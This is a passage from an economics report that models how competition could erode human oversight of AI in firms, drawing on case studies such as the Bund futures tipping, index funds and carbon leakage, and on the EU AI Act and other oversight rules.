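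Ride-hailing also spread quickly, but price explains less of its success. Uber started in New York in 2011, and by 2017 ride-hailing companies were providing more trips there than the city's taxis. If they began with 1% of trips and reached 50% in six years, the log odds of a trip being by taxi fell by 0.77 a year. Even if ride-hailing fares were 20% lower than taxi fares, the implied slope (the yearly fall in log odds divided by the price gap) would be between 3 and 4.

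That slope is too steep to be a believable measure of how passengers responded to price. Ride-hailing also let passengers order a car from their phones and see when it would arrive. New York limited yellow taxis to fewer than 14,000, while ride-hailing companies could keep adding drivers who brought their own cars. Investors covered ride-hailing companies' large losses, so fares did not always reflect costs. Low-cost AI companies might receive similar support from investors, and customers might prefer them for their speed as well as their price.

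Index funds are the closest of these cases to human oversight, because customers of the more expensive product pay for human judgement. An actively managed fund employs people to choose investments, while an index fund buys everything on a published list, such as the 500 companies in a share index. In the United States, active share funds charge on average about 0.65% of an investor's money each year and index funds about 0.05%, so active funds charge 13 times as much, a gap of 2.6 log points.

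Investors have nevertheless been slow to leave active funds, which held about 80% of the money in American long-term funds in 2010 and about half by 2024. The log odds of their share fell by 0.10 a year, which gives a slope of only 0.04 for the gap in fees. Most active funds do worse than a comparable index after fees, so better results cannot explain why investors stayed.

Active funds have survived despite charging far more than index funds, probably in part because the fees are small in dollar terms. On $10,000 of savings, an active fund charges about $65 a year and an index fund about $5. The manager deducts the fee from the fund, so investors never make a payment. They also cannot easily tell a skilled manager from a lucky one, and selling an old fund may mean paying tax on the gains. Human oversight could survive a large cost difference in the same way if it added little to what customers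 spend and they found it hard to judge the quality of the result. A company that buys a million claims decisions a year would be more likely to notice the extra cost.

### Homework help after ChatGPT

Chegg, an American company, sold students subscriptions to homework answers written by human experts. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot with a free version that could answer many of the same questions. Chegg's annual revenue fell from about $767 million in 2022 to about $618 million in 2024, and in the third quarter of 2025 it was more than 40% lower than a year earlier. A company whose revenue fell by 43% every year would have about a tenth of it left after four years.

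Chegg's case looks like a fast version of the shift from people to cheaper machines, but it can't be used to calculate a selection slope. One product is free, so the logarithm of the price ratio has no finite value. Chegg's market share is also unknown, because nobody has a reliable count of the homework questions that students ask chatbots.

Chegg lost some customers to a cheaper rival that offers the same help, which is the kind of loss that matters for oversight. Others may no longer want a separate homework service because the chatbot they use for everything else also helps with homework. Chegg also complained that fewer students visited its site because Google was answering their questions on its search page. A rival that hired experts to check its chatbot's answers would have faced the last two problems too.

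In translation or customer service, revenue figures alone cannot show whether a firm lost clients because it kept human oversight. Suppose an agency whose translators check AI output loses 30% of its revenue in a year. If its clients moved to an agency that sells unchecked AI translations, it lost them because of its oversight. If they now translate documents with software they already own, an agency without human checkers would probably have lost them too.

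### The cases on one scale

The table lists the cases except ride-hailing and Chegg, whose price gaps are unknown or infinite. The last column shows how long firms with a 10% oversight handicap would take to fall from 50% to 10% of a market at each slope.

| Established firms | Cost or price gap (log points) | Their market share | Period | Implied slope | Years at a 10% handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
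| Independent shops | 0.30 | 50% to 33% | 1977–2007 | 0.08 | 285 |
| All but low-cost airlines | 0.34 | 93% to 76% | 1990–2002 | 0.35 | 63 |
| Legacy airlines | 0.34 | 85% to 52% | 1990–2024 | 0.14 | 152 |
| Integrated steelworks, bars only | 0.075 to 0.20 | 76% to 19% | 1977–2002 | 0.5 to 1.4 | 16 to 42 |
| Makers of a brand-name pill (illustrative) | 1.6 | 90% to 20% | 1 year | 2.2 | 10 |
| Actively managed funds | 2.6 | 80% to 50% | 2010–2024 | 0.04 | 570 |

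The slopes range from 0.04 to 2.2, a far wider spread than in the factory data. The time established firms took to lose their customers varies less. Outside medicines, the log odds of their share fell by between 0.02 and 0.12 a year. At 0.10 a year, a fall from 50% to 10% takes 22 years. The size of the cost gap had little relation to how fast an industry's established firms lost share within this range. Integrated steelworks with a cost disadvantage of 20% or less lost bar customers about as fast as active funds that charged 13 times as much as their rivals.

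Factors other than cost must therefore have set the pace in several of these industries. Airlines had to buy planes, chains had to build stores, and steelmakers had to learn how to make better steel in an electric furnace. Many investors paid little attention to fees. If one of these obstacles limits how fast customers can move, doubling the cost gap will not double the speed. The earlier timelines for very large handicaps were calculated by assuming that speed rises in proportion to the cost gap, so they could be too short for firms that keep human oversight and have enough money to stay open.

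Companies that sell AI services online may face fewer of these obstacles. Generic drugs are the best example here of a market where cheap supply is ready, buyers accept that the products are equivalent, and someone else chooses for them. Even at the slope of 2.2, firms with a 10% handicap would have about ten years, but that calculation extrapolates from an 80% discount to a much smaller one. Many patients might not bother to switch to save 10%.

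Some markets also tip towards a single winner once enough customers have moved, so a steady slope would not describe them at all.

### Cheap entrants that failed

Economists study minimills and Southwest because they succeeded. An industry in which a cheaper newcomer failed is less likely to attract a study, so the cases above overstate how fast a typical low-cost entrant takes customers. Suppose entrants with the same cost advantage appear in ten industries. Established firms lose share at a slope of 0.40 in three of them and lose no lasting share in the other seven. The average slope is 0.12, but averaging only the three successes would give 0.40.

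Borenstein and Rose note that most of the low-cost airlines that entered the American market in the 35 years after deregulation later left it. They find this puzzling because these airlines seemed to have enormous cost advantages. The national market shares above include the airlines that failed, so they don't exaggerate the success of low-cost airlines as a group. But the airline industry is on the list only because that group succeeded.

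One of the largest failures came in May 2026, when Spirit Airlines, a pioneer of very low fares with no extras, shut down after 34 years. According to ITIF, Spirit began charging for luggage after finding that 30% of its passengers did not check a bag. It cut its basic fare by $20 and charged $20 for each checked bag, so passengers with one bag paid the same as before and those with none saved money. Airlines with this business model increased their share of American passengers from 2% in 2000 to 14% in 2024.

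Larger airlines then copied the idea by introducing "basic economy" tickets, which offered low fares with few extras on the same planes that carried their other customers. OPB's *Spirit Airlines ceases operations after escalating financial struggles* (2026) reports that this made it harder for Spirit to survive. Spirit accepted a $3.8 billion takeover offer from JetBlue, but the Justice Department sued and a judge blocked the deal. Fuel also became more expensive because of the war in Iran, according to The Mining Journal's *Summer travelers who relied on Spirit Airlines may struggle to find budget* (2026).

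The aviation analysts at CAPA blame Spirit's collapse on its own execution and on conditions in the American market, including high costs and limited airport infrastructure. They do not think the collapse discredits the low-fare model elsewhere. JetBlue and Breeze, another discount airline, have been moving into Spirit's former markets.

Spirit's larger rivals could compete with it without bringing all their costs down to its level, by offering a cheap ticket to the passengers who wanted one and continuing to charge other passengers more. Alder could respond to Birch in the same way, by selling unreviewed claims decisions at Birch's price and keeping its reviewers for customers who would pay for them. It might keep most of its market share, but people would check fewer of its claims.

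## Winner-take-all markets and very large firms

Most of the slopes so far come from markets that several firms shared for decades. In other markets, a small price difference moves a large share of customers, or an early lead brings further gains until one firm has nearly the whole market. A slope of 0.135 would badly underestimate how fast firms with human oversight could lose a market like that.

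### Customers who compare prices closely

In the earlier demand model, a firm that raises its price by 10% while its rivals do not keeps 1.1^(1 − *e*) of its revenue, where *e* is the elasticity of demand. Its revenue falls by 32% at an elasticity of 5 and by 58% at an elasticity of 10. If overseen firms start with half of the market and their rivals' revenue does not change, their share drops to 41% in the first case and 30% in the second.

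If this takes *T* years, the average slope is (*e* − 1)/*T*. Over five years, that is 0.8 at an elasticity of 5 and 1.8 at an elasticity of 10. Both are steeper than any slope in the American factory data, although the decline ends once customers have adjusted. An insurer that asked several claims companies for a quote on every batch of claims would be closer to the higher figure than one that renewed the same contract each year.

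### High fixed costs

Software is expensive to write and cheap to copy. Suppose Birch, the claims company without reviewers, spends $5 million a year on its system and $5 on each claim. Alder has the same costs plus a net $1 a claim for human oversight. If each company handles a million claims a year, the cost per claim is $10 for Birch and $11 for Alder.

Now 300,000 claims move from Alder to Birch. Alder spreads its $5 million over fewer claims, so its unit cost rises to $13.14, while Birch's falls to $8.85. The cost gap has grown from 10% to 49%, though the reviewers still cost the same per claim. At a price of $12, Alder loses $1.14 per claim, and Birch earns $3.15 per claim, which it can spend on a better system or a lower price.

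A market cannot keep many firms for long if they have large fixed costs and very price-sensitive customers. If every insurer would switch companies to save ten cents, competition would push the price down towards the $5 or $6 it costs to handle one more claim, and neither company could pay for its system. One would close, and the survivor could raise its price again.

### Network effects

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone network does. A simple way to include this in the replicator calculation is to let a group gain ground when it is larger than its rivals:

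yearly change in log odds = network strength × current log odds − slope × handicap

If network strength is 0.1, an invented value, a group with twice its rivals' sales grows about 7 percentage points a year faster than they do because of its size alone. With a slope of 0.135 and a handicap of 0.10 log points, the effects of size and higher costs cancel when overseen firms have 53% of the market. Above this tipping point, overseen firms gain share despite their higher costs, and below it they lose share faster and faster. Starting at 50%, they would fall to 10% in about 28 years, compared with 163 years without network effects. At a network strength of 0.5, the fall would take about nine years.

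Claims handling probably has weak network effects. An insurer gains little when other insurers choose the same company, unless their claims provide data that improves the system.

### How London lost the Bund

The best-measured case of tipping comes from trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In the 1990s, one of the most heavily traded was the future on the Bund, a ten-year German government bond. Traders want liquidity, the ability to trade at once without moving the price against themselves. Other traders supply it, so a busy exchange attracts more business.

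The London exchange LIFFE launched Bund futures in 1988, and its members traded them by shouting on a floor. In November 1990 the Frankfurt exchange DTB, later renamed Eurex, began offering nearly the same contract on an electronic system. Pirrong (2005), in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*, cites an estimate that executing a contract on a trading floor cost about three times as much as on an electronic exchange. Even so, DTB had 24% of the market in 1993 and about 35% at the start of 1997.

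In 1997, LIFFE charged about $0.66 a contract and DTB about $0.33. Both exchanges waived their fees that autumn. When the waivers ended in January 1998, DTB abolished its admission and annual fees for full members and capped the trading fees that any one user paid, so a large trader who reached the cap paid nothing for further contracts. LIFFE went back to charging 42 pence a contract. It did not cut the fee to 25 pence until April, as Paterson (1998) reported in *Liffe cuts fees as battle with Frankfurt escalates*.

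By then most of the trading had left. The table combines Pirrong's figures with those in Paterson's article and two other press reports, Verity's *Liffe still losing ground to rival* (1998) and Callaway's *Battle of the bourses* (1998).

| Date | LIFFE's share of Bund futures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | about 65% | Pirrong |
| December 1997 | 60% | Pirrong |
| February 1998 | 39% | Paterson |
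| March 1998 | about 30% | Verity |
| April 1998 | 19% | Verity |
| June 1998 | 10% | Callaway |
| July 1998 | under 5% | Pirrong |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% | Pirrong |

The press reports put LIFFE's share in 1997 higher, at 70% or 75%. Pirrong calculates that the share fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points a month during 1997 and by 8 points a month from January to July 1998. The largest monthly change, 17 points, came in January 1998, when DTB cut its fees and overtook LIFFE. An unnamed former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange said that an exchange with 45% of the market in such a contest has already lost.

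Between December and April, LIFFE's log odds fell by 5.6 a year. In the previous section's cases, apart from medicines and ride-hailing, the rate never exceeded about 0.12. Pirrong concludes that a difference of about 3% in total trading costs was enough to tip the market. Dividing 5.6 by 0.03 gives a slope of nearly 190, which is too steep to reflect a response to cost alone.

Most of Frankfurt's later cost advantage resulted from trading moving there from London. Pirrong estimated how far a large order shifted the price on each exchange, and added the fees. In October 1997, an order for 100 contracts cost about $4 a contract less in London. By January it cost 50 cents less in Frankfurt for traders who had reached the fee cap, and by March those traders saved $6 a contract on an order for 200. His method probably exaggerates these differences, but Frankfurt's fee advantage was never more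 than about 66 cents.

The usual measure of liquidity is the spread, the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell. LIFFE's spread gave little warning, because it barely widened until the exchange's market share was below 20%. *Electronic versus open outcry markets* (Breedon and Holland, 1998) found that the variable costs of trading were similar on LIFFE and DTB. The Bank of England published the paper on 30 January 1998, the month DTB took the lead.

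### Why the Bund moved

Cantillon and Yin (2010), in *Competition between Exchanges*, studied which exchanges traders joined, using monthly records of 518 trading groups from 1990 to 1999. In their account, German banks gave DTB its first volume. In July 1991, several of its founding banks agreed to stand ready to buy or sell Bund futures there at any time. DTB then attracted traders who cared less about liquidity or wanted its other products. Of its 331 new members, 74% had belonged to neither DTB nor the London exchange, so much of its growth came from newcomers rather than traders leaving London.

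Low liquidity held DTB back for years. Cantillon and Yin estimate that in January 1995 the median trader would have needed a discount of 0.71 marks a contract to make up for DTB's lower trading volume. DTB charged only about 0.50 marks, so even free trading would not have been enough. By January 1998 the discount needed had fallen to 0.04 marks.

The analysis gave little support to two popular explanations. German traders showed no special preference for DTB, and new rules that let foreign firms join had little effect on its membership. If DTB had waived its 102,000-mark admission fee from the start, it would have reached half of all memberships at least a year and a half sooner. Pirrong gives more weight to foreign access, because about 18% of DTB's Bund business came from the United States by October 1997. Both could be right, since a few large members can do a lot of trading.

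Many firms belonged to both exchanges, so traders could try Frankfurt without giving up London. Cantillon and Yin had expected this to help DTB, the newcomer, but they estimate that DTB would have reached half of all memberships almost four years earlier if traders had been forced to choose. Their study doesn't explain why trading tipped when it did, and membership shares changed smoothly throughout.

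Pirrong expects tipping of this kind to be rare, because it needs a newcomer with loyal customers who bring a lot of business and an incumbent that is slow to cut prices. When Eurex tried to take US Treasury futures from the Chicago Board of Trade a few years later, the Chicago exchange cut its fees just before the launch. Eurex had no group of American banks behind it and won only a trivial share in its first months. Cantillon and Yin (2011), in a later article also called *Competition between Exchanges*, call it a puzzle that trading in the same security is often split between several venues.

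LIFFE moved its remaining Bund trading to an electronic system like its rival's in August 1998, but the traders who had left did not return. In a market with strong network effects, a company that reconsidered its use of human reviewers only after it began losing customers could also be too late to win them back.

### Superstar firms

In most industries the leading firms take a large part of the market rather than all of it. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) measured this concentration using census records of 676 American industries, mostly from 1982 to 2012. They calculated the share of sales held by each industry's four largest firms, the share held by its twenty largest, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and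 five equal firms score 2,000.

Average concentration rose by all three measures. The four largest firms' share of sales grew by an average of 2.3 percentage points every five years in retail and 1.0 points in manufacturing.

Labour's share of income fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. When the top four firms' share of a manufacturing industry rose by an extra 10 percentage points, the share of value added paid in wages and salaries typically fell by an extra 1.5 points. Across manufacturing, that wage share fell by 16 points in thirty years. About 13 of those points came from business moving among surviving firms towards those with lower wage shares, and about 3 came from falls in the wage share at the average surviving firm.

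This is nearly the opposite of the earlier productivity results, where improvements within firms mattered much more than shifts between them. It resembles Alchian's example of rising wages, in which an industry comes to use less labour even though no firm changes its methods. Human reviewers could become scarcer in the same way. But the shift took thirty years, and a firm can have a low labour share because it charges high prices rather than because it has low costs.

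Economists disagree about why large firms have gained so much market share. Autor and colleagues favour an explanation based on efficiency. In their model, tougher competition makes customers more responsive to price, perhaps because the internet lets them compare offers, so sales move to the most productive firms. Costly technology can have a similar effect. They give the example of Walmart, whose stock-tracking systems would arguably be too expensive for a smaller chain.

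Other economists, including Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, blame weak enforcement of competition law in the United States. Autor and colleagues reply that concentration also rose in Europe, where the authorities have been stricter, and that productivity and innovation grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. They accept that weak enforcement may matter in some industries, such as healthcare, and do not regard their evidence as final.

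The two explanations have opposite implications for oversight. If customers have become more responsive to price, a 10% handicap is more dangerous than it used to be. If large firms have grown by keeping rivals out, those that want to pay for reviewers have less to fear. Decker and colleagues found that jobs became less responsive to productivity after 2000, which seems to favour the second explanation. However, Autor and colleagues found that sales became concentrated faster than employment did, so customers may have moved to the leading firms without jobs moving to the same extent.

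### Concentration in AI services

The market for AI language models has so far become less concentrated, even though a leading model is expensive to train and costs very little to run for each additional customer, which could favor a single dominant firm. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023, equivalent to about two equal firms, to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The four largest companies still had 81% of the market.

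*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) analyses requests that developers sent to different AI models in 2025 through the marketplace OpenRouter. A small number of companies dominated translation, programming, and legal and health-related tasks, while some other uses were less concentrated.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that, among models anyone can download and run, a few families received most of the requests, but older versions remained in use beside newer ones. One likely reason is that customers had already built the older versions into their software. A snapshot of demand cannot show how quickly customers replace older versions.

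These figures describe companies that sell models, while Alder and Birch buy them. If both can buy the same model at the same price, concentration among the sellers gives neither an advantage over the other.

### How size can protect oversight

A dominant firm can afford human oversight more easily than a small one. Autor and colleagues confirm that larger firms have higher markups, so they can usually absorb an extra cost more easily. Large firms also spread fixed costs, such as random audits or compliance with the GDPR, over more sales.

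A large enough market share can even offset the extra cost of human oversight. In the example with high fixed costs, Alder pays $1 more than Birch on every claim, but it has the lower unit cost if it settles more than about 55% of the market's two million claims. At 70%, its unit cost is $9.57 and Birch's is $13.33, so Alder could undercut Birch and keep its reviewers. In the network example, firms with human oversight that began with 60% of the market would reach 90% in about 20 years. The same market could therefore end up with people checking almost every claim or almost none, depending on which company was ahead when the market tipped.

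Large customers can influence which company wins the market. The German banks gave DTB enough business to survive until it could compete on price. A few big insurers that wanted people to check their claims could do the same for Alder by committing their business to it before Birch had built a lead. Alder could also match a cheaper rival's price early, as the Chicago Board of Trade did, and pay for its reviewers out of profit.

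A dominant firm would still be free to dismiss its reviewers. Its owners would gain almost all the money saved, and customers who objected would have few alternatives. If Birch came to dominate, a new company with reviewers would start with a higher unit cost and few users, even if oversight had become cheap by then. A lead can also disappear quickly. In December 1997 LIFFE still had 60% of Bund trading, above the tipping point in both examples here, and seven months later it had less than 5%.

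## Rules that impose oversight on every competitor

If a law makes every claims company pay for reviewers, Alder, which already employs them, no longer has a cost disadvantage against Birch. Customers pay most of the added cost. If both companies raise their price by the full dollar, from $12 to $13, a claim costs 8.3% more. An insurer that leaves one claims company usually goes to another, so a price rise across the whole market reduces demand less than the same rise at a single firm. The number of claims would fall by about 4% if the market's elasticity were 0.5, an invented but plausible figure, and by less than 1% if it were 0.11, the figure for the average Hungarian firm.

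### When one firm in ten ignores the rule

Suppose firms with 90% of sales obey the law, which raises their costs by 10%, while the rest secretly go without reviewers. Suppose also that both groups set prices as the Belgian manufacturers did, passing on about 60% of their own cost increases and matching about 40% of their rivals' price rises. Compliant firms would then raise prices by 9.6% and violators by 3.6%.

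If a tenth of the market evaded the rule, compliant firms would charge $13.15 for a claim that used to cost $12 and earn $2.15, while violators would charge $12.43 and earn $2.43. If only one firm employed reviewers, it could raise its price by just 6%, to $12.72, and would earn $1.72. The rule would therefore still protect most of a compliant firm's profit per claim.

Violators can still grow, because their costs are lower. The table uses selection slopes from three earlier cases: mature factories, young high-tech firms and generic drugs. The last column shows the share of violators that regulators would have to catch and bring into compliance each year to keep violators at 10% of the market.

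| Selection slope | Violators' share after 10 years | Years until violators have half the market | Share to catch each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 11% | 163 | 1.2% |
| 0.40 | 14% | 55 | 3.5% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 10 | 18% |

At ordinary slopes, even a slow regulator can contain the violators it starts with, but new violators are a bigger problem. If each year 2% of compliant firms quietly drop their reviewers and regulators catch 18% of violators, violators' market share settles at 10% even if skipping oversight gives them no competitive advantage. A slope of 0.135 raises that share to about 11%, and a slope of 2.2 raises it to 35%.

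How many firms break the oversight rule depends partly on the fine. Birch saves $1 million a year, or 8.3% of its $12 million revenue, by going without reviewers. Breaking the rule is profitable if this saving exceeds the fine multiplied by the yearly chance of being caught. If that chance is 20%, the fine would have to exceed 42% of a year's revenue to deter Birch.

Actual maximum fines are far lower. The compliance guide *Human Oversight* puts the maximum fine for breaking the human-oversight article of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Small and mid-sized firms face the lower of the two, so Birch would risk at most $360,000. With a 20% chance of being caught, a 3% fine deters only firms whose oversight costs less than 0.6% of revenue.

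Orders to comply probably matter more than fines. The EU's AI Office, which directly supervises some companies, can order a company to comply and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. A year of these charges at the maximum rate, plus a 3% fine, would come to 8% of annual revenue, almost as much as Birch saves. A violator may also face lawsuits, or lose insurers that do not want to share the liability.

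### Oversight duties as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest requirement for human oversight, but it does not yet bind anyone. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

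Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Existing factories had a similar advantage under the US Clean Air Act. Birch could launch an unreviewed system in November 2027 and keep using it, but it would have to leave the design mostly unchanged while its rivals improved theirs.

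The Act may not cover Alder and Birch at all. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance, but it is less clear whether claims handling counts. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, groups routing insurance claims with credit scoring as uses that a company cannot dismiss as just a chatbot.

Some narrower duties already apply. The table sets them beside the EU's postponed rules and a voluntary agreement in the United States.

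| Rule | Whom it covers | What it asks for | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Designs that let people understand, override and stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Firms that use those systems | Competent overseers with authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Firms that make important decisions about people by machine alone | Usually, a right for the person affected to have a human intervene | May 2018 |
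| California health insurance law | Health insurers | A clinician's decision before a denial on medical grounds | January 2025 |
| US and EU airline rules | Airlines that fly large passenger jets | Two pilots on the flight deck | Long-standing |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six AI developers | Safety teams, outside auditors and board review | December 2026 and January 2027 |

Airlines show how well a common rule can protect oversight. Every airline had to fly with two pilots, so low-cost carriers could not save money by using one, even though they undercut the older airlines for decades and competition reduced spending on nearly everything else.

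In other industries, lawmakers are moving AI rules into existing safety law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, AI in machinery will mostly be covered by the EU's machinery rules instead of the AI Act. The European Commission must add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the machinery rules.

The White House accord has no legal force. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, and Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of control: monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should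 police themselves.

In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to hold the first board review by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also leaves out rivals such as DeepSeek, which has 13% of the market. Even if every signatory complied, the situation among developers would therefore resemble the 90% case above. However, for companies as large as the signatories, an audit adds little to the cost of each sale.

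### Duties on developers and duties on users

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can interpret and override their output and halt them safely. Designing a stop button is mostly a one-time expense, which the developer can spread over all its customers. If Alder and Birch buy the same system, both pay for the button in the price, so neither gains an advantage. But Birch can have the button without employing anyone to watch the system.

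*Article 26* covers that second step. Firms that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people draw salaries, so this duty is closer to what Alder pays for. Firms may still organise their staff and resources as they like. A bank or insurer can satisfy the duty to monitor its systems by following the governance rules in existing financial law.

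Oversight must be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but neither article generally requires a person to check every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police and border authorities if the law considers it disproportionate.

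A company can therefore satisfy a loosely worded rule with a formal sign-off that almost never changes the outcome. If reviewers cost $40 an hour, Alder's $1.30 a claim pays for about two minutes of review. Birch could have someone click "approve" every six seconds for about 7 cents a claim. Both companies could then report that a person had approved every decision, but the rule would have removed less than a tenth of the cost gap, leaving Alder with a handicap of about 9%.

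IAPP reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. People who do look at each case may trust the machine too readily, which is known as automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to help overseers stay aware of this bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers does too little to address the system's design and the context in which people use it, and that regulators would find the duty hard to enforce.

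Instead of counting signatures, regulators could insert decisions known to be wrong into the queue and record how many the reviewers reverse. Birch would then have to pay reviewers for enough time to find them, which would bring its costs closer to Alder's.

### Evidence from carbon pricing

A rule that binds every firm in one country can still leave them with higher costs than firms abroad. Climate policy is the most closely studied example. Since 2005, the EU's Emissions Trading System has required power stations and heavy industry to hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Carbon leakage occurs when such a policy increases emissions elsewhere, for instance because production moves to a country without a carbon price.

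In *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025) compared French manufacturers' imports of goods covered by the EU's carbon-pricing system, such as steel, cement and glass, with their imports of uncovered goods between 2000 and 2019. Relative to uncovered goods, the share of covered imports that came from outside the EU rose from 29.7% to 34% between 2004 and 2019. The chance that a manufacturer bought a given covered product from outside the carbon-pricing area rose from 10.5% to 14%, so part of the shift came from firms finding new foreign suppliers.

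The log odds of European suppliers' share fell slowly, by about 0.013 a year, the same rate as for a firm with a 10% handicap at a slope of 0.135. This does not show that the suppliers had a 10% handicap, because the study does not measure their cost disadvantage. The study also covers only imports, so it does not show how much business French producers lost. Most of the change came after 2012, when the system became stricter, which suggests the decline sped up once the cost began to matter.

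Findings from other studies conflict on whether production moved at all. Coster and colleagues cite Naegele and Zaklan, who found no significant leakage between 2004 and 2011, and Colmer and others, who found that regulated French firms did not increase their imports relative to unregulated ones. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* describes research that found the emissions trading system did not lead the vast majority of the German companies studied to invest more abroad. But Kuusi and Wang found that the EU's imports became more carbon-intensive, and an analysis published by VoxEU found that heavily polluting activity grew abroad as regulated emissions fell at home.

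The early results are weak evidence that firms can safely bear a cost their competitors don't, because permits were cheap for years and governments gave many of them free to exposed industries. More recent costs have been noticeable but bearable. The Bundesbank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (2026) finds that changes in EU carbon pricing hurt regulated firms' finances by an amount that "appears manageable".

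Forecasts tend to show more leakage than researchers have found afterwards. In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), leakage averaged 27% across 25 modelling studies, or 27 tons of added emissions elsewhere for every 100 tons cut. Individual estimates ranged from −8% to 90%. Some of this leakage has no parallel in AI oversight. For example, when regulated countries burn less fuel, fuel becomes cheaper and other countries burn more.

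The predicted leakage rate fell by almost 5 percentage points for each additional 10 percentage points of world emissions under a carbon price. In one of the studies that Chen and colleagues review, Paroussos and others looked only at leakage caused by competition between producers and predicted that it would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's effort. How well a rule on AI oversight works might likewise depend less on how many countries adopt it than on whether the main competitor does.

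### Foreign rivals and access to the market

A government can also apply its rule to what foreigners sell in its market. From 2026, the EU charges importers of certain goods for the carbon emitted in making them. In a simulation by Coster and colleagues of a carbon price of €100 a ton, adding a matching charge at the border reversed the shift towards foreign suppliers. With the border charge, the emissions behind French manufacturers' inputs fell by 3.1% instead of 0.4%, and manufactured goods became 1.4% more expensive instead of 0.9%. The simulation includes only French buyers, so it doesn't cover how the rest of the world would respond.

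The AI Act applies directly to foreign companies if people in the EU use what their systems produce, so it needs no border charge. Recital 22 gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign one to run a high-risk system abroad and send back the results. Without this rule, an insurer in Paris could avoid the Act by sending its claims to a version of Birch in Texas.

Foreign firms have good reason to comply if the market is large. Suppose Birch makes 30% of its sales in Europe, where prices have risen by roughly the cost of review. Leaving would mean giving up a profitable business. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls it the "Brussels effect" when companies go further and follow EU rules worldwide because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two. That could easily happen with a stop button. It is less likely with reviewers, because Birch pays for them claim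 by claim and can save a dollar on every American claim it settles without them.

When European firms sell abroad, they can still face rivals that don't need human overseers. *Article 2* of the Act covers companies located in the EU that use AI systems, even if their customers are elsewhere. If Alder were based in Dublin and its work counted as high-risk, it would need overseers for claims from Chicago, while a Texan rival would not. The carbon border charge has the same gap. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, points out in *Export Carbon Leakage* (2026) that the charge does nothing for EU producers selling in countries with a lower carbon price or none.

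A company that exports a lot could lose substantial sales. If Alder made 40% of its sales outside Europe and raised its prices there by 10%, then at the Hungarian exporters' elasticity it would lose 29% of those sales, or about 12% of its total. It could avoid this by opening an American subsidiary without reviewers, as long as the people and systems doing the work were actually outside the EU.

AI work could move abroad faster than steel production, because an insurance claims decision costs nothing to ship and doesn't require a new plant. It is also harder to inspect. Customs officials can estimate the carbon emitted in making a ton of steel from the mill's production method, but a claims decision looks the same whether a reviewer in Texas spent two minutes on it or six seconds. European regulators would have to rely on records from a company outside their territory, or make the European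 insurer that bought the decision responsible for checking those records.

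## New firms without oversight and old firms that abandon it

Most of the timelines so far are for firms that keep their reviewers and lose customers. Human oversight can also decline because new firms open without it or existing firms drop it. Both can happen even if no customer leaves a firm with human oversight because of its price.

### Selection and change in one equation

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, separates these causes. Suppose Alder has people check every claim and Birch has them check none. Each has half of the market, so people check 50% of all claims. Over the next year Alder's market share falls to 48%, and its reviewers start to skip one claim in ten. People now check 90% of Alder's 48%, or 43.2% of all claims. The fall of 6.8 percentage points has two parts:

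- **Selection.** Alder loses 2% of the market, where it used to check everything, which takes away 2 points.
- **Change within firms.** Alder checks 10% less of the 48% it still has, which takes away 4.8 points.

For any number of firms, the equation is

change in average oversight = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the fraction of a firm's claims that it checks, Δ*z* is the change in that fraction, and *w* is the firm's new market share divided by its old one. The covariance and the average both weight firms by their original market shares. In the example, *w* is 0.96 for Alder and 1.04 for Birch.

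The 2-point loss is a made-up figure, and measured selection is slower. With a 10% handicap and a slope of 0.135, selection would lower the average by about a third of a point in the first year. Alder would lower it by the same amount if its reviewers skipped one claim in 150.

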